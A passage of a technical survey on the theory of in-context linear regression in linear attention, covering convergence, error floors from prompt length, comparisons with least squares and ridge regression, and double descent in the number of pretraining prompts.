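The loss depends only on the product of v and B, so gradient flow keeps v² minus the sum of the squared entries of B constant. This difference starts at zero, so v can reach zero only if B does too, and training could stop only at the minimum or the origin. At the origin the layer always predicts zero, and a start this small already gives a lower expected error than that. Since gradient flow never raises the expected error, the weights cannot reach the origin, so training converges to the minimum. The same argument applies with label noise if Γ* includes the noise term.

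The path to the minimum depends on the parameters. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that training only rescales features along fixed principal directions when the query and key matrices start at a small multiple of the identity. According to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), separate key and query matrices can follow a markedly different path from a single merged matrix. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends the convergence proof to softmax attention when the prompts are long enough.

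In practice, training uses a finite number of steps and random batches. Li and colleagues trained one-layer linear attention in 20 dimensions for 10,000 steps with 128 prompts per step, at several noise levels and with correlated task coefficients. The test risks matched the theoretical curves, but each plotted result was the best of 20 training runs, or of more than 20 when the coefficients were correlated. The agreement confirms that ordinary training can reach the minimum, but not that every run does.

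### The error floor from short pretraining prompts

Once pretraining has fixed Γ*, a user can still supply a test prompt of any length M. Zhang and colleagues give the resulting risk for any outputs whose relevant moments are finite. In the notation used here, with Γ for the noiseless Γ* and a for the coefficients of the best linear predictor, their Theorem 4.2 is

```
risk  =  E[(y − a·x)²]                            best linear predictor
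      +  (1/M)  tr(ΣΓ²Λ)                          variance
      +  (1/N²) aᵀ Γ²Λ (Λ + (tr Λ) I)² a          squared bias
```

where Σ is again the covariance matrix of yx. The first two terms have the same form as for any fixed Γ. The bias arises because Γ is smaller than Λ⁻¹. Specifically,

I − ΓΛ = (1/N) Γ(Λ + (tr Λ) I),

so the layer's shortfall in estimating a is of order 1/N, and its contribution to the squared error is of order 1/N². However long the test prompt, this part of the error remains as a floor.

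The 1/N² rate needs N to be large compared with the dimension, because Γ itself depends on N. For Λ = I and noiseless pretraining the floor is exactly

|a|² ((d + 1)/(N + d + 1))².

At d = 20, doubling N from 40 to 80 divides the average floor by 2.7 rather than 4. For noiseless linear tasks with w drawn from a standard Gaussian, Zhang and colleagues bound this floor by (1 + 2d + κd²) tr Λ/N², where κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of Λ to the smallest. When Λ = I, the bound is 2.3 times the exact value at d = 20 and N = 40, and it is below the error of always answering zero only when N exceeds d + 1.

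Label noise in pretraining raises the floor, since it increases the shrinkage. The worked example has d = 20, |w|² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. With weights tuned for prompts of length N, its excess risk is

(26/(N + 26))² + (N/(N + 26))² · 26/M.

| Pretraining length N | M = 10 | M = 40 | M = 400 | M → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.572 | 0.527 | 0.522 |
| 40 | 1.110 | 0.394 | 0.179 | 0.155 |
| 400 | 2.296 | 0.577 | 0.061 | 0.004 |

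The row for N = 40 corresponds to the fixed step size of 40/66 in the previous section. In this example, the floor becomes the larger part of the error once M exceeds N²/26, which is about 62 examples for N = 40 and about 6,150 for N = 400.

Pretraining on long prompts also increases the error on short ones. The layer tuned for 400 examples barely shrinks its estimates, so on a prompt of ten examples its error is more than twice that of always answering zero. Wu and colleagues estimate this effect, up to constants, for inputs whose variances fall as λ_i = i⁻ᵃ with a > 1 and noise at least comparable to the signal. When the prompt length M is well below the pretraining length N, the excess risk is of order N^(1/a)/M, which is (N/M)^(1/a) times what weights tuned for length M would give. For a = 2, pretraining on prompts a hundred times too long makes the excess risk about ten times as large.

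Pretraining on a mixture of prompt lengths produces weights that are a compromise between the lengths but favour the short ones. The length N enters the risk only through 1/N, so the best weights for a mixture depend on the average of 1/N. Equal numbers of prompts of every length from 1 to 80 give the same weights as prompts that all have about 16 examples. In the worked example, these weights give a floor of 0.38, compared with 0.06 for weights tuned only to length 80.

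These floors also assume that the layer divides by the number of examples. The layer that Li and colleagues study only sums over them, so its estimate of w grows with the prompt. In the worked example, weights tuned for 40 examples would give an estimate that is on average six times too large at 400, giving an excess risk of 28. Li and colleagues also trained single models on all prompt lengths up to 30, 50 or 80. Linear attention generalised to longer prompts less consistently than H3, a different kind of sequence model whose learned filter can weight examples by position.

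### Tasks with a shared mean

When the prior is centred on zero, the layer can store only the typical size of the tasks. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (Zhang, Wu and Bartlett, 2024) centres the prior on a vector m instead, so that all tasks share a component. An ideal predictor would store m and use the prompt only to estimate how w differs from it.

Linear attention cannot do this. With the prediction ŷ = x_query·Γg, the average risk depends on the tasks only through E[wwᵀ], so a large shared mean has the same effect on the weights as a large variance in that direction. The shared mean also breaks the sign-flip symmetry that justified a = b = 0, so the discarded weights might help. The weight vector a can store a fixed vector, but it enters the prediction through a·SBx_query, where S is the sample covariance of the prompt, and the random variation of S adds error to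 its contribution.

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that, for any choice of its weights, the attention layer's risk exceeds that of a slightly larger model by at least

2mᵀΛm / (3(N + 1)).

The larger model adds a linear version of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the component that follows attention in each block of a transformer. This MLP can read x_query directly and add m·x_query to the prediction. The block then takes its gradient step from m rather than from zero:

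ŷ = x_query·[ m + Γ(1/N) Σ (y_i − m·x_i) x_i ].

The best Γ is still Γ*, and the minimum risk no longer depends on m. Gradient flow converges to m and Γ* from any starting point if it acts on these two quantities directly. The convergence proof does not cover training the block's own weight matrices.

Suppose d = 20 and N = 40, there is no noise, both covariances are identity matrices, and every coordinate of m is 10. The best block then has an excess risk of 6.9. Attention alone has an excess risk of at least 39 by the bound, and the best layer with a = b = 0 has 114. The gap shrinks as 1/N with longer prompts, so "irreducible" here means that no choice of attention weights removes it at a given prompt length.

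Zhang, Wu and Bartlett find the same pattern in a six-layer GPT-2 model trained on these two kinds of task:

| Mean of the task vectors | Loss with MLP | Loss without MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in every coordinate | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| 10 in every coordinate | 0.013 | 8.871 |

The linear theory does not predict these values, because the GPT-2 model has softmax attention and several layers. But removing the MLP matters far more when the tasks share a mean, as the theory suggests.

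### Low-rank weights

The key and query matrices in a transformer often have fewer rows than the inputs have coordinates, which limits the rank of Γ. If Γ has rank r, it can use only r directions of the input. Li and colleagues show that the best symmetric Γ keeps the r directions with the largest μ_i and applies the usual shrinkage to them. The minimum risk is given by the formula for a general prior, with the sum stopped after r terms.

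The excess risk depends on how unevenly the directions contribute to the output. The table shows it as a share of the signal's variance for d = 20 and N = 40 without noise. In the second case, μ_i is proportional to 1/i, as in the task distribution that Li and colleagues use in their low-rank experiment.

| Rank r | Equal μ_i | μ_i proportional to 1/i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
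| 10 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Each lost direction reduces the benefit by the same amount when all directions contribute equally, but when the contributions decay, half the directions give most of the benefit. Attention layers that Li and colleagues trained at these four ranks matched their formula.

### Fine-tuning for a single task

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on one target task so that it no longer needs examples in its prompt. Lee and colleagues calculate what this does to linear attention when the target is a single task vector w_0. They start from a layer pretrained on very long prompts, so that Γ = Λ⁻¹, and add a constant entry of 1 to each column of the prompt. Fine-tuning minimises the zero-shot error, the error on a prompt that contains only the query.

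If all the weights can change, one family of solutions sets Γ to zero, stores w_0 in the vector a of the value matrix, and uses the constant entry to give every column the same attention score. When the prompt contains only the query, the output is exactly w_0·x_query. When the prompt also contains examples, the layer averages over all the columns, and the average tends to zero because the inputs and outputs have mean zero. The few-shot error therefore approaches the error of always answering zero, even on w_0. Minimising the zero-shot error doesn't determine the weights uniquely, so the theorem doesn't determine which solution training finds. In the paper's five-dimensional experiment, the fully fine-tuned layer followed the curve for one member of this family.

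Freezing the key-query matrix and training only the value matrix prevents most of the damage. The best a is then w_0/(d + 4), which leaves a zero-shot excess risk of 2/(d + 4) times the signal variance w_0ᵀΛw_0, or 8% of it for d = 20. v can take any value, because it has no effect without examples. At v = 1, the layer's estimate on a long prompt converges to w + w_0/(d + 4), so the few-shot excess risk is w_0ᵀΛw_0/(d + 4)² on every task. That is 0.17% of the target's signal variance for d = 20.

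Adding a few-shot loss on the target task lowers v to (d + 3)/(d + 4) in the limit of long prompts. This removes the remaining few-shot error on w_0 but makes the error on the opposite task, −w_0, four times as large.

Lee and colleagues observed the same trade-offs in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, on the humanities questions of the MMLU exam benchmark. Full fine-tuning raised zero-shot accuracy but lowered accuracy with seven examples in the prompt. Training only the value matrices gave a similar zero-shot accuracy and preserved the seven-shot accuracy. Adding the few-shot loss helped further on humanities questions but hurt on science and engineering questions. Lee and colleagues take these results to support only the direction of the effects, partly because the model may already have been instruction-tuned.

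## Comparison with least squares and ridge regression

Linear attention multiplies the average g of the products y_i x_i by a fixed matrix Γ. Least squares and ridge regression multiply the same vector by a matrix computed from the prompt's own inputs. Comparing their errors therefore shows how much keeping Γ fixed increases the error. Below, the inputs have covariance Λ = I unless stated otherwise.

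### The exact least-squares risk

Let Q = Σ x_i x_iᵀ, which is MS in the earlier notation. With at least d examples, least squares estimates w by

Q⁻¹ Σ y_i x_i = w + Q⁻¹ Σ ε_i x_i.

For given inputs, the last term has mean zero and covariance σ²Q⁻¹, so the excess risk is σ² times the expected trace of Q⁻¹. Q is a Wishart matrix, and the mean of its inverse has a short derivation. The j-th diagonal entry of Q⁻¹ is 1 divided by a squared length. To get this length, write the j-th coordinate of all M inputs as one vector and remove whatever the other d − 1 coordinates can explain by linear regression. The remainder is a Gaussian vector in M − d + 1 dimensions, so its squared length is a chi-squared variable with M − d + 1 degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom has mean 1/(k − 2) if k > 2 and an infinite mean otherwise. Each diagonal entry of Q⁻¹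 therefore averages 1/(M − d − 1), which gives

risk = σ² (1 + d/(M − d − 1)) for M > d + 1.

Duraisamy proves this formula alongside the one for the gradient step. The formula does not depend on w or, for general inputs, on Λ, because rescaling an input coordinate rescales its fitted coefficient by the inverse factor. Every input direction adds the same error, even one that hardly affects the output.

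### Fewer examples than dimensions

When M < d, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the prompt exactly. The usual choice is the shortest, known as the minimum-norm solution. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) points out that gradient descent started from zero converges to this solution.

This solution can only use the part of w that lies in the span of the M inputs. A random M-dimensional subspace contains on average a fraction M/d of the squared length of w, and the rest is squared bias. For the noise term, M and d swap roles, because the matrix to invert is now the M × M matrix of inner products between inputs. The result is

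excess risk = |w|² (1 − M/d) + σ² M/(d − M − 1) for M < d − 1.

The worked example again has d = 20, |w|² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. The excess risk falls to 0.775 at nine examples and then climbs to 4.6 at 18. It is infinite at 19, 20 and 21 examples, then falls to 5 at 22. This fall, rise and second fall is called double descent.

The peak comes entirely from noise. Without noise, the excess risk falls in a straight line to zero at M = d and stays there. When M is close to d, the inputs barely vary in some direction, and least squares fits the noise with a huge coefficient along that direction. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) traces the peak to the norm of the fitted coefficients. At 22 examples, the expected squared norm is 6, compared with 1 for the true w. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019), which also gives exact risks for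 finite samples, places the peak where the inverse Wishart matrix has no finite expectation.

The average can be infinite even if only some prompts give terrible predictions. For M ≥ d, the excess risk on a random prompt has the same distribution as σ² times the ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, with d and M − d + 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, its median is about 11 at 20 examples and about 2 at 22. Rare prompts with nearly degenerate inputs raise the averages far above these medians.

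This peak appears as the prompt length varies. Lu and colleagues find a separate peak, caused by estimating Γ, as the number of pretraining prompts varies.

### One gradient step against least squares

In this example, the gradient step with the best step size has an excess risk of 26/(M + 26). *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same risk with w drawn from a Gaussian prior. With 22 examples, the gradient step's excess risk is 0.542, compared with 5 for least squares. With 40 examples, it is 0.394, compared with 0.263. Least squares has the lower risk from 33 examples onward.

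Setting the two formulas equal gives the crossover for any noise level:

M = (d + 1 + dσ²/|w|²)² / (d + 1).

Without noise, the crossover is at d + 1 examples, so least squares has the lower test error almost as soon as it has enough examples to determine w. If the noise variance equals |w|², the crossover is at about 4d, or 80 examples for d = 20. Duraisamy similarly finds that a single gradient step compares best with least squares when the noise is high. The comparison slightly favours the gradient step, because its best size depends on the ratio of noise to signal, which pretraining can build into the weights and least squares doesn't use.

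A fixed Γ cannot produce a peak like the one at M = d, because the prediction does not involve inverting a matrix computed from the prompt. Its error is a polynomial in the inputs and the noise, so all its moments are finite. Even the untuned full step Γ = I has an excess risk of only 1.18 at 22 examples.

On long prompts, the tuned gradient step is less accurate than least squares. Its excess risk approaches [(d + 1)|w|² + dσ²]/M, while that of least squares approaches dσ²/M. In the example, the gradient step's limiting risk is 5.2 times that of least squares, so it needs about five times as many examples for the same accuracy. The extra term, (d + 1)|w|²/M, is the error from random inputs, which least squares removes by inverting Q.

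### Ridge regression as the best possible predictor

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients, which keeps the inverse under control. If w has a Gaussian prior with covariance ψ²I, the right penalty gives the estimate

(Q + (σ²/ψ²) I)⁻¹ Σ y_i x_i.

By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior density of w (its density given the prompt) is, up to a constant,

−(1/2σ²) Σ (y_i − w·x_i)² − (1/2ψ²) |w|².

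This expression is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian and its mean is also its peak. Finding the peak is the ridge regression problem, so the posterior mean is the ridge solution. The posterior mean minimises expected squared error under any posterior, so no predictor does better on average over tasks from this prior. Wu and colleagues state the result separately for each set of inputs, so ridge regression is optimal even when the inputs drawn are unfavourable. Another predictor can still do better for a particular w. For example, a predictor that always uses that w has no excess risk.

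Dividing through by M makes the resemblance to linear attention visible:

```
ridge:              ( S             +  (σ²/ψ²)/M           I )⁻¹ g
linear attention:   ( ((N+1)/N) Λ   +  (tr Λ + σ²/ψ²)/N    I )⁻¹ g
```

The second line uses the population-optimal Γ* from the previous section. It replaces the prompt's S with the population covariance Λ, and its penalty is larger by tr Λ/N to account for the variation in S. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) also requires fixed weights when it sets up an approximate softmax attention model to imitate ridge regression.

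The ridge error also has a simple form for given inputs. The posterior covariance is σ²(Q + (σ²/ψ²)I)⁻¹. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s, the expected squared error in the coefficient is therefore

ψ²σ² / (σ² + ψ²Ms).

The corresponding term for least squares is σ²/(Ms), which is infinite at s = 0. The ridge error never exceeds the prior variance ψ², so ridge regression has no peak at M = d. More generally, its average error can never rise with M, because ridge regression is the best possible predictor here and discarding an extra example is always an option.

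### The Marchenko–Pastur law

To average the ridge error over prompts, we need the distribution of the eigenvalues of S. In high dimension the Marchenko–Pastur law supplies it. Let d and M grow together with M/d = α. Although every eigenvalue of Λ is 1, those of S spread over the interval from (1 − 1/√α)² to (1 + 1/√α)², with density

α √((s₊ − s)(s − s₋)) / (2πs),

where s₋ and s₊ are the two endpoints. If α < 1, a further share 1 − α of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. The mean is always 1 and the variance is 1/α. With twice as many examples as dimensions, the eigenvalues still range from 0.09 to 2.91. At α = 1 the interval reaches down to zero, which is where least squares fails.

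Now scale the signal to 1 by setting ψ² = 1/d. Averaging the ridge error over this law gives a limiting excess risk of

e = ½ [ 1 − α − σ² + √((α + σ² − 1)² + 4σ²) ].

Lu and colleagues and He and colleagues both derive this limit, in different notation. The formula is easier to interpret as the solution of an equation, set beside the limit for the tuned gradient step:

```
ridge:      e  =  (e + σ²) / (e + σ² + α)
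one step:   e  =  (1 + σ²) / (1 + σ² + α)
```

The test errors of the gradient step and ridge regression differ only in how much of the signal acts as noise. For the gradient step, the full signal variance of 1 does. Ridge regression estimates the coefficients jointly, so it can subtract most of the signal, leaving only the part it gets wrong, e, as noise.

The table compares the excess risks in the worked example. The first two columns of risks are exact for d = 20, and the ridge column gives the high-dimensional limit at the same ratio M/d. For M < d, the least-squares column gives the risk of the minimum-norm solution.

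| Examples M | Least squares | Tuned gradient step | Ridge (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.778 | 0.722 | 0.640 |
| 18 | 4.600 | 0.591 | 0.431 |
| 22 | 5.000 | 0.542 | 0.355 |
| 32 | 0.455 | 0.448 | 0.231 |
| 40 | 0.263 | 0.394 | 0.175 |
| 400 | 0.013 | 0.061 | 0.013 |

Ridge regression has about the same error as the gradient step on short prompts and as least squares on long ones. Around the crossover at 32 examples, the gradient step and least squares both have nearly twice the error of ridge regression.

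### When linear attention is nearly optimal

Wu and colleagues conclude that pretrained linear attention is nearly Bayes optimal, which here means nearly as good as ridge regression. Whether this holds depends on the noise, and the clearest exception is the noiseless case, σ² = 0. There, the one-step equation above gives an error of 1/(1 + α) of the signal variance, whereas least squares has no error for α above 1. A gradient step of size η recovers ηs times the true coefficient along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s. At α = 2 the best step size is 2/3, so the step recovers from 6% to 194% of a coefficient, depending on the direction, and a third of the signal variance remains as error.

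The gap is just as clear at finite size. On 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, the best possible single layer of linear attention leaves 21/61 of the signal unexplained, or about 0.34, while the 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues leaves less than 0.001. That transformer is therefore not computing one gradient step, and predictors with several layers can do much better than a single layer of linear attention.

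With noise, dividing one of the equations above by the other shows that the excess risk of the tuned gradient step is at most 1 + 1/σ² times that of ridge regression. The signal variance is 1, so 1/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. If the noise is as strong as the signal, the bound is 2. In the worked example the bound is 5, and the actual ratio is already 4.7 at 400 examples.

The gap looks smaller in terms of total risk, because both predictors share the unavoidable σ². At 400 examples the total risks differ by only 18%. He and colleagues bound this ratio in the high-dimensional limit. When σ² + α > 1, the total risk of the tuned step divided by that of ridge regression is at most

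1 + 1 / [σ² (1 + σ²/α)(1 + σ² + α)].

Their theorem concerns a gradient step on centred inputs, which has the same limiting risk. At α = 2 and σ² = 1, the bound is 1.17 and the true ratio is 1.06. At the same α and σ² = 0.25, the bound is 2.09 and the true ratio is 1.49. As the noise goes to zero, the bound goes to infinity, and so does the true ratio if α > 1.

Wu and colleagues treat inputs with unequal variances λ_i. They assume that the total signal variance ψ² tr Λ is at most a constant times σ², which excludes the noiseless case. Up to constant factors, the ridge excess is then

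Σ min(σ²/M, ψ²λ_i),

with high probability over the inputs. A direction is worth learning if its contribution ψ²λ_i exceeds σ²/M, the cost of estimating one coefficient. Otherwise ridge regression mostly ignores it and loses ψ²λ_i.

For linear attention with weights tuned to prompts of length N, the excess has the same first term plus another. Writing μ_M = σ²/(ψ²M) and μ_N = σ²/(ψ²N), the second term is

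```
ψ² (μ_M − μ_N)²  Σ  min(λ_i/μ_N², 1/λ_i) · min(λ_i/μ_M, 1)
```

If M and N are within a constant factor of each other, this is at most a constant times the first term, so linear attention matches ridge regression up to a constant, which the theorem does not specify. The equal-variance calculation suggests how large that constant can be when the signal is several times stronger than the noise.

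The match can fail when M and N are far apart. Wu and colleagues work out three examples in which the test prompts are shorter than the pretraining prompts by at least a constant factor, and σ², ψ² and tr Λ are all of order 1. The entries give the order of the excess risk.

| Input variances | Ridge | Linear attention tuned to N |
|---|---|---|
| 1/s in each of s directions | min(1, s/M) | the same, if s < M or s > N²/M |
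| i⁻ᵃ, with a > 1 | M^(1/a)/M | N^(1/a)/M |
| 2⁻ⁱ | (log M)/M | (log N)/M |

In the last two rows, the numerator is roughly the number of directions that the predictor fits. Ridge regression fits as many as M examples can support. Linear attention shrinks its estimates as if there were N examples, so it fits more directions, and each adds an error of order 1/M. When the variances decay exponentially, there are few extra directions, so pretraining on 10,000 examples and testing on 100 only doubles the order of the error, compared with the tenfold increase found earlier for variances i⁻².

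The first row leaves out the range of s between M and N²/M, where linear attention can do worse than always answering zero. In one example, 400 directions share the variance equally, the pretraining prompts have 400 examples, the test prompts have 40, and signal and noise both have variance 1. The exact formula for a fixed Γ then gives linear attention an excess risk of 2.67, compared with 1 for always answering zero and 0.95 for the ridge limit.

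## Exact limits when pretraining data are finite

Pretraining on unlimited prompts gives the best matrix, Γ*. With only T prompts, it gives an estimate Γ that is random because it depends on which prompts were drawn. The error in Γ adds tr(Λ(Γ − Γ*)G(Γ − Γ*)ᵀ) to the test risk.

The size of this term depends on how T compares with d². Each pretraining prompt gives one number to fit, the output of its query, and the prediction x_query·Γg is linear in the entries of Γ. T prompts therefore give T linear equations in d² unknowns. For d = 20 there are 400 unknowns, so with fewer than 400 prompts, many different matrices fit every pretraining output exactly, including the noise.

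### How many tasks stochastic gradient descent needs

The bound that Wu and colleagues prove for stochastic gradient descent limits the expected gap between the risks of the trained Γ and Γ*. It has two parts. One is the error that would remain after T steps on the exact expected loss, and it decays exponentially. The other comes from the randomness of the prompts and is at most a constant times

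(ψ² tr Λ + σ²) D_eff / T_eff, where T_eff = T/log T.

The effective dimension D_eff counts the entries of Γ that T prompts can influence:

D_eff = Σ_i Σ_j min{1, (T_eff γ₀ λ_i ω_j)²}.

Here γ₀ is the initial step size, and λ_i and ω_j are the eigenvalues of Λ and G. The product λ_i ω_j measures how strongly the loss depends on entry (i, j) of Γ. An entry counts fully if its product exceeds 1/(γ₀T_eff). Training barely changes entries with smaller products, so they add little noise.

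When Λ = I, all d² entries have the same product, so they cross the threshold together once T_eff reaches about d². This gives the d²/T rate from the first section. Wu and colleagues also write that a "dimension-independent" number of tasks is enough, which is consistent with this rate because the bound depends on d only through the eigenvalues. If the input variances fall quickly, extra coordinates add almost nothing to D_eff, and the bound still holds with infinitely many of them. But D_eff grows as d² when the variances are equal, so the number of tasks needed then depends on the dimension.

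Wu and colleagues work out three cases with σ², ψ² and tr Λ all equal to 1. The last two rows require T_eff to be much larger than N³.

| Input variances | Order of the bound |
|---|---|
| 1/s in each of s directions, s ≥ N | s²/T_eff, once T_eff > s² |
| i⁻ᵃ, with a > 1 | T_eff^(1/a − 1) log T_eff, once T_eff is large enough for a given N |
| 2⁻ⁱ | (N² + log² T_eff)/T_eff |

For a = 2, the bound falls as 1/√T, ignoring logarithms, which is slower than d²/T. But the bound is still smaller than d²/T until T reaches about d⁴.

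*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) finds instead that, with stochastic gradient descent and equal variances, pretraining succeeds with on the order of d prompts, each containing on the order of d examples. The two counts agree if the number of queries per prompt is also proportional to d, because d prompts with d queries each supply d² outputs to fit.

### A second ridge regression, over prompts

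A bound with an unspecified constant cannot show whether more data ever hurts. For that, Lu and colleagues replace gradient descent by a complete fit. Their Γ minimises

Σ_t (y_t − ŷ_t)² + (T/d) λ |Γ|²,

where t runs over the T prompts and |Γ|² is the sum of the squared entries. This is ridge regression again, but it estimates d² weights from a set of prompts, whereas the ridge regression of the previous section estimated d coefficients from the examples in one prompt. Most of the results concern the limit λ → 0. When several matrices fit the data exactly, this limit picks the one with the smallest entries.

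Lu and colleagues draw a fixed list of k task vectors from a standard Gaussian, and each pretraining prompt uses one of them at random. Test tasks are either "old" (from the list) or "new" (freshly drawn). Here M = N. The inputs have covariance I/d, so the signal variance is 1 and always answering zero gives a total risk of 1 + σ².

In these units it is convenient to write the prediction as x_query·Γh, with

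h = (d/N) Σ y_i x_i.

For a given task, h equals w plus a random error. When d is large, this error has variance q = (1 + σ²)/α in every coordinate, where α = N/d. The unbiased choice is now Γ = I. The model's extra column of weights for the average of the y_i² does not affect the limiting errors.

In the high-dimensional limit, α, κ = k/d and τ = T/d² stay fixed as d grows. N grows in proportion to d because estimating w takes about d examples, and k does too because learning how the tasks vary takes about d tasks.

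### The random-matrix calculation and its gaps

For a fixed Γ, the test error depends on two numbers, one linear in Γ and one quadratic. Lu and colleagues prove this with exact moments at every finite d, after replacing the Gaussian tasks by vectors of fixed length √d. The difficulty is that the fitted Γ contains the inverse of a random matrix with about d² rows. The calculation replaces that inverse by a deterministic one:

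1. Remove one prompt from the pretraining set. An identity for matrix inverses expresses the effect of putting it back through a single number, a quadratic form in that prompt's data.
2. This number is a sum of very many terms and hardly fluctuates, so replace it by its average for the prompt's task.
3. Replace the products of the prompt's data by their averages in the same way.
4. By symmetry, every task should give nearly the same number, so use one common value.
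5. Solve the equation that this common value must satisfy.

The outcome is that Γ behaves on average like

R (R + (q + ξ)I)⁻¹, where R = (1/k) Σ w_j w_jᵀ.

R is the covariance matrix of the listed tasks, and ξ is an effective penalty that solves

ξ m(q + ξ) − τλ/ξ = 1 − τ.

Here m(z) is the average of 1/(r + z) over the eigenvalues r of R, which follow the Marchenko–Pastur law with κ in place of α. As λ goes to zero, ξ also goes to zero if τ > 1 but stays positive if τ < 1, so having too few prompts shrinks the average Γ even without a penalty.

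The replacements are the heuristic part. Each leaves an error, and Lu and colleagues list conditions under which these errors vanish but do not prove that the conditions hold. The usual theorems do not apply directly, because the data for each prompt are products of random vectors and many prompts share a task. No full proof seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Landau theory of quenched criticality in linear in-context learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes the solution as its starting point. The support for the solution is numerical, from simulations with d = 100 in which the average errors lie on the predicted curves.

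### Double descent in the number of pretraining prompts

The formulas are simplest when the list of tasks is unlimited (κ → ∞), as in the setting of Wu and colleagues. Then R = I, and old and new tasks have the same error. Let

s = α/(α + 1 + σ²)

be the share of the signal that the best Γ explains, and let P = 1 + σ² − s be its total risk. Without a penalty, the general formula reduces to

```
τ < 1:    risk = (1 − τ) s  +  P/(1 − τ)
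τ > 1:    risk = P τ/(τ − 1)
```

This is the least-squares error from the previous section with d replaced by d², M by T, |w|² by s and σ² by P. When the unknown is Γ, any error that remains with the best Γ acts as noise, including the error from short prompts. The risk is therefore infinite at τ = 1 even when the outputs are noiseless, as long as the prompts are finite.

With very long prompts, s = 1 and P = σ², so the limit is 1 − τ + σ²/(1 − τ) below the peak and σ²τ/(τ − 1) above it, as Lu and colleagues state. The table compares this limit at σ² = 0.1 with the worked example from earlier sections, where N = 2d and σ² = 0.25.

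| τ = T/d² | Long prompts, σ² = 0.1 | N = 2d, σ² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always answer zero) | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 6.41 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 6.98 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| unlimited | 0.10 | 0.63 |

In the long-prompt column, the risk first falls to 0.63 at τ = 0.68 and then rises to the peak. The worked example has no such initial fall, because the noise P slightly exceeds the signal s. The fitted layer does worse than always answering zero until T passes about 2.03d², or roughly 800 prompts for d = 20.

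Above the peak, finite pretraining adds P/(τ − 1) to the risk, where P is the risk of the best layer. When T is large, this is close to P·d²/T, so for a complete fit the constant missing from the d²/T rate is P. Getting within 10% of P requires 11d² prompts.

A ridge penalty removes the infinite peak. With long prompts, σ² = 0.1 and τ = 1, the formula for general λ gives a risk of 0.37 at the best penalty. The peak depends on fitting a fixed data set completely. Language models are usually trained on each piece of text about once, and Lu and colleagues do not expect double descent to carry over to training that never repeats data.

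The same formulas cover the nonlinear rules y = f(w·x) + noise that Letey and colleagues study. The linear part of f is the signal, and the mean square of the remainder adds to the noise variance σ². For f = sin, the linear part has variance 0.368 and the remainder 0.064, so the risk cannot fall below σ² + 0.064. If f has no linear part, as with f(z) = z², all of f counts as noise, and the risk is V/(1 − τ) below the peak and Vτ/(τ − 1) above it, where V is the mean square of y. Neither longer prompts nor more tasks change this, and pretraining only does harm. The derivation adds another heuristic by treating w·x as exactly standard normal for every task.

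### A limited list of tasks

With k tasks, R is the only information pretraining provides about the task distribution. Given unlimited prompts, the layer recovers a fraction r/(r + q) of w along an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue r. Its estimate therefore depends strongly on the prompt in directions where the k tasks vary a lot, and only slightly where they vary little.

For τ > 1 and no penalty, the formulas of Lu and colleagues rearrange into

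```
old tasks:    P τ/(τ − 1)
new tasks:    Q  +  P (1 + q) m/(τ − 1)

P  =  σ² + average of  q r/(r + q)
Q  =  σ² + average of  q (q + r²)/(r + q)²
m  =         average of  1/(r + q)
```

where the averages run over the eigenvalues of R. P and Q are the risks on old and new tasks with unlimited prompts. The average m has a closed form, m = 2/(b + √(b² + 4q/κ)) with b = q + 1 − 1/κ, and P and Q follow from m and its derivative with respect to q.

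The factor (1 + q)m explains why a small pretraining set raises test error more on new tasks than on old ones. Random errors in Γ are largest in directions where h hardly varied during pretraining, that is, where r + q is small. Old tasks rarely point in those directions, so the errors in Γ affect them little, whereas a new task is as likely to point there as in any other direction.

### Why longer prompts can hurt

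In the next table, σ² = 0.1 and τ = 2. The pretraining and test prompts get longer together, and always predicting zero gives a risk of 1.1.

| α = N/d | κ = 0.5, old | κ = 0.5, new | κ = 2, old | κ = 2, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.47 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.48 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 5.50 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

With twice as many tasks as dimensions, longer prompts reduce every error. With half as many tasks as dimensions, the error on new tasks falls slightly as prompts get longer, then grows without limit.

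The cause lies in the directions that the listed tasks do not cover. If κ = 0.5, half the eigenvalues of R are zero. Along those directions h contains no signal during pretraining, only its random error of variance q. A fit without a penalty still assigns weights to them, by matching this error to the noise in the outputs. The longer the prompts, the smaller q is and the larger these meaningless weights become. A new task then puts real signal into the same directions, and the layer multiplies it by the large weights. For noisy outputs, long prompts and τ > 1, the added risk is about

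(1 − κ) ασ² / ((1 + σ²)(τ − 1)),

which is proportional to the prompt length.

The harm comes from pretraining on long prompts with too few tasks. Lengthening only the test prompts does no such harm, because for a fixed Γ it just reduces the variance.

Lu and colleagues trace the unlimited growth to the missing penalty. If the prompts become infinitely long first and λ goes to zero afterwards, the meaningless weights vanish, and for κ below both τ and 1 the risk on new tasks is

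1 − κ + σ² + σ²κ²/((τ − κ)(1 − κ)).

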